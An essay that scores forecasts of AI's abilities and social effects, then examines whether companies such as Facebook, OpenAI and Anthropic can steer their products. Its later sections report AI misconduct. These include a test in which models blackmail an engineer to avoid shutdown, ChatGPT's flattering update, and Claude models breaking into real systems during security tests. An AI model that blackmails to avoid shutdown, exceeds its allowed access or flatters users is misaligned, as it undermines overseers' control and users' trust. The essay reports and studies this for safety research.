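Forecasts of what AI will be able to do should be checked separately from forecasts of how it will change society. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made both kinds when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years software would read scans better than people. Software did become good at reading some kinds of scan, but the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55 percent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016.

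### What AI would be able to do

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

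Professional forecasters had made a similar mistake a year earlier, when the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid them to predict scores on a set of competition math problems. They expected the best model to get about 13 percent right by June 2022, but it got 50 percent.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews leading AI researchers, also underestimated the pace of AI progress, and he explains why he changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He had once said on the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people do, by 2040. Early in 2026 he still thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by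 2030.

Patel's argument starts from mathematics. In 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. The Olympiad gold followed in 2025, and in the fall of 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel largely accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why a result holds, whereas an AI company mostly wants a training method that works, even if no one knows why. He thinks trying many combinations of known ideas could be enough to find one, and AI is already very good at that. Patel adds that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's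 progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI.

The argument is weakest where it moves from proofs to experiments. A computer can check a proof with little computation, but testing a new training method may require an expensive run on thousands of chips. If an AI has a thousand ideas and the company can afford to test only ten, the extra ideas help little unless the AI is also good at choosing which ten to test.

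Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects slower progress. In November 2026 he debated Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, on Patel's podcast. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will speed up its own improvement enough to surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In April 2025 he had appeared with Tamay Besiroglu in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, which compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, when more horsepower was only part of the change and farming, law, finance and transport had to change too. Erdil's dates also seem to have moved earlier, although "AGI" and "full automation" may not mean quite the same thing.

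Patel's revised view is still a forecast, and he could be wrong again. The Olympiad and Millennium problem results are better evidence because they have happened. But both involve answers that somebody can check, and forecasts about the physical world have often predicted change too soon. In 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have a million driverless taxis on the road within about a year. Even Patel, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work, because it doesn't learn on the job as people do.

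### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

Some prominent forecasts of AI's social effects from 2023 and 2024 were specific enough to test.

More than sixty countries held national elections in 2024, and many people expected deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI) to swing some of them. In December 2023 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told the Associated Press that he expected "a tsunami of misinformation", though he hoped to be wrong. A month later, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary, which Biden still won. A political consultant had paid a magician $150 to make the recording.

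Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections, which the magazine *Wired* had collected. In 39 of them, nobody was trying to deceive anyone. Journalists in Venezuela, for instance, used AI newsreaders so that the government couldn't arrest the real ones. People could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during several major elections, and researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI had changed an election result.

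These counts omit any fakes that went undetected, and nobody has measured how many votes deepfakes changed. Still, if a deepfake had decided a national election, somebody would probably have noticed by now. The closest case was in Romania, where the constitutional court annulled a presidential election in December 2024, but the suspicion there concerned a coordinated campaign on TikTok, not deepfakes.

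The forecasters may have worried about the wrong use of AI. Shortly before the 2024 US election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. On a 100-point scale, likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points toward Harris, and likely Harris voters who talked with the pro-Trump one moved 1.5 points toward Trump. The 3.9-point shift is several times the effect researchers usually find for a television ad. But the volunteers had agreed to the conversation, and few voters would choose to argue at length with a campaign's chatbot.

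### Entry-level jobs

In July 2023 Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, predicted that most of India's outsourced programmers would be gone within two years. This did not happen, and in 2025 India's technology industry employed more than five million people and was still adding jobs. A more careful version of this worry was that firms might hire fewer beginners if AI could do the routine work given to them.

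The best American evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of these firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, up to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how exposed the work is to language models. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent after November 2022, while in the other three it grew by about 10 percent. The shortfall compares the first change with the second:

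0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

There are about 19 percent fewer young workers in exposed jobs than there would be if those jobs had kept pace. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent. The gap arose mostly because the firms hired fewer young people, not because they let more of them go.

Critics offered other explanations when the first version of the study appeared in August 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, while others pointed to overhiring by technology firms, remote work and noise from the pandemic. Some of these explanations have become less convincing. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and kept growing long after interest rates had peaked. It remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer jobs. It appears mainly in occupations where people hand tasks to AI, while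 employment is flat or rising where they use AI to help with their work.

Other objections have held up better. Jobs more and less exposed to AI were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The gap also shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for how much education each occupation requires. That could mean that graduates are having a bad few years for some other reason, or that AI competes most directly with what people learn in college. The researchers call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

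In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to monthly government records through December 2024. They compared changes in the same way as the study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges. Most employers had introduced chatbots, and workers reported benefits, but the estimates rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. According to *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an account of the same research, this also holds for early-career jobs.

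The results may differ partly because the Danish records stop eighteen months before the American ones. The two studies also measure different things. A firm that hires fewer beginners may not change the pay or hours of its existing staff, although the Danish study also looked at whole workplaces and should have picked up some of this. If AI is the main cause of the American gap, Danish records for 2025 and 2026 should begin to show fewer young people in the same occupations. Young Americans in exposed jobs are clearly falling behind, but nobody knows how much of that is due to AI.

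### Emotional dependence

In August 2024, OpenAI warned in its safety report on the model GPT-4o that users might form social relationships with the chatbot and need less human contact. The company and researchers at MIT then tested this by having 981 adults use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

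In an experiment, the people who used ChatGPT most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. Newspapers reported this widely, but the experiment doesn't show that heavy use was the cause. The researchers randomly assigned voices and topics, but participants decided how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. There was also no group without a chatbot. The experiment could test the effects of the voices and topics, and they made fairly little difference.

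Later trials tested the question more directly. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano had 183 people either talk with a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days, and found no significant difference in their social lives. In 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran trials with 3,532 people, adjusting the model to make its behaviour more or less relationship-seeking. Over a month, people came to enjoy the relationship-seeking versions less, yet grew more attached to them and more inclined to seek out AI companions in future. Their mental and social health did not improve. Wanting something more while liking it less is a common pattern in addiction, so this result supports OpenAI's warning better than the first trial did.

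In a Stanford review of research on AI in education, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found trials in which tools built for wellbeing improved students' resilience and sense of connection, but none in which they reduced depression, anxiety or stress.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people. The estimate depends on how much attachment the company counted as heightened, and outsiders can't check it.

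### Learning

In April 2023 Sal Khan, whose nonprofit Khan Academy offers free lessons online, said in a talk that AI could bring "the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen". The linguist Noam Chomsky had already dismissed ChatGPT as high-tech plagiarism and a way of avoiding learning.

By June 2026, Stanford's collection held 1,686 papers on AI in education, but Walker and colleagues judged that only 52 gave strong evidence about cause and effect. In general, students learned more when they used AI to understand new material than when they used it to produce work for them, though neither use helped consistently. The longest gains the reviewers describe lasted about a week, and most of the new studies took place in colleges.

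The harm from letting AI do the work is fairly well documented. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high school students a chatbot based on GPT-4 during math practice. The students solved 48 percent more practice problems than classmates without it, but scored 17 percent lower than those classmates on an exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers mostly avoided the loss.

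One of the studies in the Stanford review found signs of the same effect outside an experiment. An online math program had some text practice problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, and others built around graphs, which are harder to paste. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. They also did worse on the text problems in supervised tests.

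Reviewers of this research disagree about how hopeful to be. In *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know*, Meltzer (2026) summarizes the Stanford review as finding that most AI tools don't help students learn. Schwartz (2026), in the Education Week article *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, reports that some uses look promising but almost all come with caveats. The economist David Deming, one of the researchers behind the adoption surveys, became more optimistic after reading 75 studies. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), he counts 49 with broadly positive results, 16 with mixed or no effects and 10 with negative ones.

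These readings are closer than they look, because if 49 of 75 studies are positive, AI often helps but does not help consistently. Deming also worried that researchers might bury unwelcome results, so he checked the 14 studies that he could confirm had published their plans in advance. Nine of those were positive, or 64 percent, against 65 percent overall. That is reassuring, but with only 14 studies, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 87 percent. Another reason for care with such counts is an audit described in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026). It found serious flaws in studies that pool other studies of AI in education, all 39 of which had favored AI.

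In the same month, Jing Liu of the University of Maryland got opposite results from two studies of AI in education (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). In Arizona, 6,000 middle schoolers had access to an AI math tutor called Goblins. Those who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end test than similar students who used it less, though they may just have been more interested in math. At Maryland, Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses. The assistant reduced students' engagement and hurt their grades. The Maryland study should count for more because it assigned the AI at random.

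There is therefore no evidence yet for an effect as large as Khan forecast. Bill Gates made a more modest forecast the same month, and it was more accurate. He said that within 18 months AI would be working as a teacher's aide and giving feedback on writing. Chatbots could do that by then, and the Stanford reviewers found that students who get feedback from AI can do as well as or better than those who get it from teachers.

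### Visits to websites

Magazine publishers worried about AI answers before Google launched them for everyone. In 2023, staff at *The Atlantic* estimated that an AI-powered Google would fully answer about three-quarters of the searches that might otherwise lead people to its site. In February 2024, the research firm Gartner predicted that search engine use would fall 25 percent by 2026 as people turned to chatbots.

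Gartner seems to have been wrong, because Google reported record use of its search engine at the end of 2025. The publishers better understood the mechanism, which is that people keep searching but stop clicking on the results.

Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary link on 8 percent of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. Hardly anyone clicked the links inside the summary. The study was observational, so the summaries may not have caused the difference. Google tends to show them for plain questions, which people might have settled without a click.

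Publishers' own figures have fallen further. Chartbeat, which measures traffic for news sites, found that visits from Google search to more than 2,500 sites dropped by a third in the year to November 2025. A rough calculation suggests that the summaries can't explain all of it. If they appear on 40 percent of searches and cut clicks from 15 to 8 percent, then 100 searches produce

0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 8 = 12.2 clicks

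instead of 15, a drop of about 19 percent. Changes to Google's ranking, weaker interest in the news after the 2024 election and people asking chatbots directly may account for some of the rest.

The clearest causal evidence comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early versions of the chatbot were not much use. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 percent relative to the other sites. Language models had been trained on the programmers' answers, so they may have reduced the supply of their own training data.

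### Music that few people play

AI can add a large amount of new music to a service without changing much about what people listen to. The French music service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). These tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of listening. Deezer found that up to 85 percent of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, with people uploading songs and having software play them to collect royalties. If the same proportion held now, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up less than half a percent of all listening.

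The quality of the music is probably not the reason. In a blind test that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97 percent of people could not tell two AI songs and a human one apart. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which must lower its figures, so they can't be used to predict what would happen on a service that recommended AI songs like any others.

Listeners on other streaming services may already hear more AI-generated music than they realize. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57 percent of some 53,000 people who joined Deezer that October brought playlists containing at least one AI-generated track. In a survey across eight countries, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. However, one track in a playlist of hundreds is little exposure, and Deezer benefits from concern about AI-generated music because it sells its detection software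 to other companies.

### Personal advice and companionship

Commentators often say that nobody expected so many people to confide in chatbots. In a study of about a million ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI and outside economists classed 1.9 percent of messages as being about relationships or personal reflection. Users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so roughly 50 million a day were of this kind. The same year, Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers and found that 72 percent had tried an AI companion, a term it defined broadly.

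People had foreseen for decades that computers would be used for therapy and companionship. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Also in 1966, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues suggested that a computer could treat several hundred patients an hour. Sherry Turkle wrote about people turning to machines for company in her 2011 book *Alone Together*. In 2021 a team at DeepMind listed 21 risks of language models, including the risk that users would trust and confide in humanlike chatbots.

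Earlier writers mostly failed to foresee which product people would confide in. They imagined robots or special companion programs, and such programs did exist, but few expected people to take their troubles to the same general assistant that fixed their spreadsheets. The people building that assistant don't seem to have given this possibility much weight either. In its March 2023 safety report on GPT-4, OpenAI discussed "overreliance", but meant users believing wrong answers. In April 2025, an overly flattering ChatGPT update got through the company's tests.

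Court filings that cite invented cases are a better example of a surprise. In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief citing several decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and the researcher Damien Charlotin has since recorded hundreds of similar incidents around the world. People in the field knew that language models invent facts, but hardly anyone seems to have predicted that so many lawyers would submit the results to a court without checking them.

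### The forecasts scored

Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would master competition mathematics, but those who made the boldest forecasts about society mostly expected too much change too soon. This fits the argument that people and organizations set the pace of change. It may also reflect selection, because forecasts of small, slow effects rarely make the news. Forecasts of a mechanism close to the product, such as an answer that saves the user a click, did better than forecasts of a result for a whole country or profession.

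| Forecast | Kind | Degree | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes would decide elections in 2024 | Right: fakes did reach voters | Wrong: no known result changed | Wrong |
| AI would take most outsourced coding jobs in India by mid-2025, and entry-level work generally | Undecided: young Americans in exposed jobs are falling behind, but the cause is unclear | Wrong for India, undecided elsewhere | Wrong for India, undecided elsewhere |
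| People would become emotionally dependent on chatbots | Right for some users | Undecided | Undecided: the forecast had no date |
| AI would transform education for the better | Undecided: it depends on how students use it | Undecided: no evidence of lasting gains | Undecided: the forecast had no date |
| AI answers would cut visits to websites | Right | Undecided: AI's share of the fall is unknown | Right: visits fell soon after Google launched them |
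| Use of search engines would fall 25 percent by 2026 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

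## Whether creators control what their products become

The makers of a product are usually the first people in a position to act on a forecast about it. To steer its effects, they need four things:

- **Authority:** nobody else can overrule their decision.
- **Knowledge:** they know what effects the product is having.
- **Technical ability:** they can change the product in a way that changes those effects.
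- **Incentive:** they have more to gain than to lose from the change.

If any one of these is missing, the other three may not help much. WhatsApp's founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, for example, disliked advertising so much that they charged users a small yearly fee instead, and in 2012 they published an explanation of why they didn't sell ads. But they lost the authority to decide when they sold the company to Facebook in 2014. Acton left in 2017, giving up shares worth about $850 million, and Koum left the next year. WhatsApp introduced ads in 2025.

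### Founders' votes

Founders normally lose votes as they sell shares to the public. To avoid this, many create two classes of shares and give their own class more votes. Suppose the founders own 15 of a company's 100 shares, and each of theirs carries ten votes while each of the others carries one. They then have 150 of the 235 votes, or 64 percent.

Google adopted this arrangement when it went public in 2004, and Facebook had it when it went public in 2012. Page and Brin gave up their management jobs in 2019 but still hold just over half of Alphabet's votes. Zuckerberg owns less than 15 percent of Meta's shares but has about 60 percent of the votes, according to the brokerage Webull. In 2019 some shareholders proposed that Facebook appoint an independent chairman. About two-thirds of outside investors' votes were for the proposal, but it failed because Zuckerberg opposed it.

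These founders had plenty of authority. After Google went public, Brin and Page could have outvoted almost anyone who wanted the kind of advertising they had warned about in 1998, but by then they also wanted it.

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with a more elaborate arrangement. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale. The buyers got little say in return. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds one special share, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. That share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, and all the ordinary shares together carry the rest.

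The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each. Anthropic seems to have had about 17 billion shares in all, based on other figures in the filing, so the seven owned roughly 10 percent of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. If they all do, they will own about 2 percent of the company and still have more than half of the votes. Their control ends once the joint company has included fewer than three of them for 90 days. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the special share is voted the same way as the public's shares.

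A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Its trustees, who include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, receive no shares. It isn't obvious whether the founders or the trust would win a dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the trust isn't public, so outsiders can't check all the details.

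People who defend founder control usually say that it protects a company from shareholders who want quick profits. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* gives this as the purpose of supervoting shares. Facebook provides at least one good example. In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced a change to its feed and predicted that it would reduce the time people spent on the site. The share price fell by more than 4 percent the next day, but Zuckerberg could ignore the drop because he controlled the company.

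Investors have also done well in companies that founders control. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose data Lichtenberg cites, found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies can most easily demand extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the difference. Shareholder returns also don't measure effects on users.

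The main objection is that nobody can correct a founder who is wrong or whose aims change after twenty years. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, accepts that the arrangement could protect long-term research but notes that a few people's views on safety and acceptable uses may shape Claude for years.

I think this disagreement depends mostly on where the pressure to do harm comes from. Giving founders extra votes helps if the pressure comes from shareholders, but not if it comes from competitors or the founders' own ambitions. The history of search and social networks suggests that it comes from competitors or founders. Google began selling ads four years before it had public shareholders, and Facebook carried ads from its first year, although both companies had private investors early on.

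### Nonprofit control at OpenAI

OpenAI tried to solve the problem by giving authority to people with no financial stake. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and left the nonprofit's board in charge of the whole organization.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive for not being consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, most likely for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but OpenAI's value lay largely in its staff and its access to Microsoft's computers, and the board couldn't force the staff or Microsoft to stay.

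In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end its nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a different restructuring that October. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent in the corporation and the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

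This structure may change too. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement if it got in the way of going public. OpenAI has changed its rules about who controls it more than once, usually when it needed a great deal of money.

### Facebook's user votes

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of use, and many people concluded that it was claiming permanent rights over their photos and messages. After protests it restored the old terms and promised users a say in future changes. If more than 7,000 people commented on a proposal, users would vote on it, and the result would bind the company if more than 30 percent of active users took part.

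| Vote | Votes cast | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New terms, April 2009 | about 666,000 | 60 million | 0.33% | 74% in favor, and Facebook adopted them |
| New privacy policy, June 2012 | about 343,000 | 270 million | 0.04% | 87% against, and Facebook adopted it anyway |
| Ending the votes, with other changes, December 2012 | about 669,000 | 300 million | 0.07% | 88% against, and Facebook adopted them anyway |

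The turnout threshold was never realistic, and it became harder to reach as Facebook grew. By the end of 2012, meeting it would have taken more than twice as many voters as an American presidential election draws. Most users probably never heard about the votes, and few people want to compare two versions of a privacy policy.

Facebook argued that the system had come to reward the number of comments rather than their quality. It had a point, since campaigners had asked supporters to post the same text to trigger a vote. But if Facebook had wanted to know its users' views, it could have cheaply surveyed a random sample of 2,000 of them, after explaining the issues properly. The results would have been accurate to within about two percentage points. Instead, it ended user voting after a non-binding vote on whether to keep it.

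### The 2018 ranking change

Facebook's leaders could change the feed whenever they liked. The change Zuckerberg announced in January 2018 shows how much they knew about its effects and what they did with that knowledge.

The aim was to show people more posts that led to "meaningful" interactions, especially with friends and family, and fewer videos to watch passively. According to documents that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a simple reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. A post that made 40 people argue at length in the comments would therefore score 1,200 points, more than a post that 1,000 people liked.

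Facebook's staff soon noticed that publishers and political parties had learned divisive posts now did better. One Polish party told the company that the change had led it to raise its share of negative posts from about half to 80 percent. Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation and violent content were especially common among posts that people reshared. They proposed that Facebook stop favoring posts that seemed likely to spread through long chains of resharing. Facebook did this for posts about politics and health. According to an internal memo from April 2020, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it further if that meant a real loss of meaningful interactions.

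By that point the company had knowledge, authority and technical ability, but it seems to have lacked enough incentive. Likes and comments had been declining in 2017, and some staff believed the change was partly meant to reverse this.

The history of the "angry" emoji suggests a less calculated explanation. In 2017 Facebook gave it five times the weight of a like. Staff warned that this would favor provocative posts, and later found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation. The company reduced the weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. According to the *Washington Post*, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were just as active as before. Facebook gave up almost nothing by making this change, so greed alone doesn't explain very well why it took three years. Large companies have many teams, each with its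 own targets, and a warning from one team can go unheeded for a long time.

Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, many of which had been growing for decades. Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to suppose that the company promoted anger for profit, because advertisers don't want their ads next to angry posts. He also pointed out that the 2018 change had reduced the time people spent watching viral videos. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Facebook wanted people to be angry, but it doesn't address the narrower charge that the company wanted comments, knew that anger produced them, and accepted the result. It is uncertain how much damage followed, especially since the 2020 experiments with Facebook's ranking found no measurable effect on users' political attitudes.

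### What Instagram's researchers found

The ranking documents came from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who copied thousands of internal pages before leaving in 2021. Those pages also included research on teenagers who used Instagram. On a 2019 slide, the researchers wrote, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

The company replied that this number covered only girls who already had problems with body image, and that some of the research involved just a few dozen teenagers. In one survey, it had asked about twelve issues, such as loneliness, anxiety and sadness. On all of them except body image, girls who were struggling said more often that Instagram made things better than that it made them worse.

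These are fair criticisms of how newspapers reported the research. Asking teenagers whether an app makes them feel worse is a weak way to find out whether it does. But Instagram was better placed than anyone to get stronger evidence, because it could change the app for a random group of users and compare them with the rest.

Instagram tried changing one feature suspected of causing harm. In 2019 it began hiding the number of likes from some users, but its researchers saw no change in overall measures of wellbeing. In 2021 it made hiding them optional. The company knew about a harm but not which feature to change. Public disclosure may also reduce what companies know in future, since a company that expects its research to appear in the newspapers has a reason to do less of it.

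### The flattering ChatGPT update

AI companies face the same difficulties, along with a new one that comes from how they make their products. The April 2025 update to ChatGPT is the best documented example. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened. (Sycophancy is the usual term for a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them.)

OpenAI had prepared several changes to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They included newer data, better use of what the chatbot remembered about each user, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal was one of several scores that the model learned to raise during reinforcement learning. Each change had looked good when tested separately.

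A useful signal could cause trouble. Suppose a user shows the chatbot a bad business plan, and OpenAI scores two possible answers from 0 to 1 for quality and for how much users like them.

| Answer | Quality | User approval | Total if approval counts for 30% | Total if approval counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Warm praise | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

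In this invented example, training favors honesty at a weight of 30 percent and flattery at 40 percent, so a fairly small change in the weights can reverse what the model learns. OpenAI believes something like this happened when the combined changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

The company then reviewed the new model before release. The model did well in automatic tests, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tried it by hand felt that its behavior was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone than about flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery internally for some time, but its release process had no specific test for it. The company gave the test and trial results more weight than the experts' impressions and released the model.

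OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

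In its first public explanation, part of which appears in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to hold back a release over behavior problems, even when other measurements looked good.

OpenAI corrected its model's flattery in less than a week, compared with three years for Facebook's angry emoji. Once OpenAI understood the problem, it met all four conditions. Its incentive was unusually clear because users were posting absurd examples of the flattery online, which made the company look foolish. If a model made people slightly more dependent on it each month, the change would be much harder to notice, and users might give the model excellent ratings.

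### Behavior that nobody wrote

Facebook's engineers could look up and change the five points they gave an angry reaction. Developers can't adjust a chatbot's tendency to flatter that way, because it comes from training rather than a line of code. They often learn how a chatbot behaves by trying it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) gives two notorious examples. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for users and made threats, and in 2025 the Grok chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" for a brief period.

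Developers can describe the behavior they want. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is a long public account of the values and character the company intends its models to have. Anthropic uses it in training, but acknowledges in the document that Claude's behavior may not always match it.

The hard part is getting training to generalize to situations that weren't in the training examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using a test on which earlier Claude models had done badly. The test gives a model a fictional job, access to tools such as email, and an unethical way to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. The researchers gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, various kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three such scenarios.

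| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, in which the AI also gives good reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Examples of advice to people with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

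Training an AI on ten thousand examples of an AI refusing to do something did little to stop it from doing almost exactly that thing. Conversations in which a person had the dilemma and the AI gave advice worked far better, with much less text. Small details of these conversations also mattered. When the researchers didn't have Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate of misbehavior was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

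Training on examples like the test improved the model's test score but didn't reduce misbehavior in separate audits that covered other situations. Developers who relied on the score could think the model had become safer when it mostly hadn't. Training on conversations about ethical advice, by contrast, improved results on an older version of the audit.

Kutasov and colleagues think the models misbehaved because their safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. Given tools and a dramatic situation, a model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that models given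 identical later training can end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first.

These results about how to train models are encouraging, and Anthropic has used such methods since. They also show how much developers still learn by trial and error. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The team also warned that developers may become less able to notice problems by reading a model's written reasoning. Newer models from both Anthropic and OpenAI do more of their thinking without writing it down.

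However, Anthropic reports in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) that Claude, working on its own, found ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in models, including privacy violations, without making them less capable. If that holds generally, developers could fix problems much faster than they do now. But Claude was improving scores on public tests, and the earlier experiments are a reason to ask whether the models also improved elsewhere.

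Developers sometimes know about a tendency and can't remove it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had deliberately switched off some safeguards for the tests, and another organization's test environment had mistakenly given the models access to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly blames two tendencies in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which the company had described in earlier safety reports. Anthropic had the knowledge, the authority and a strong incentive to remove these tendencies, but lacked the technical ability.

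### Changing a model for everyone at once

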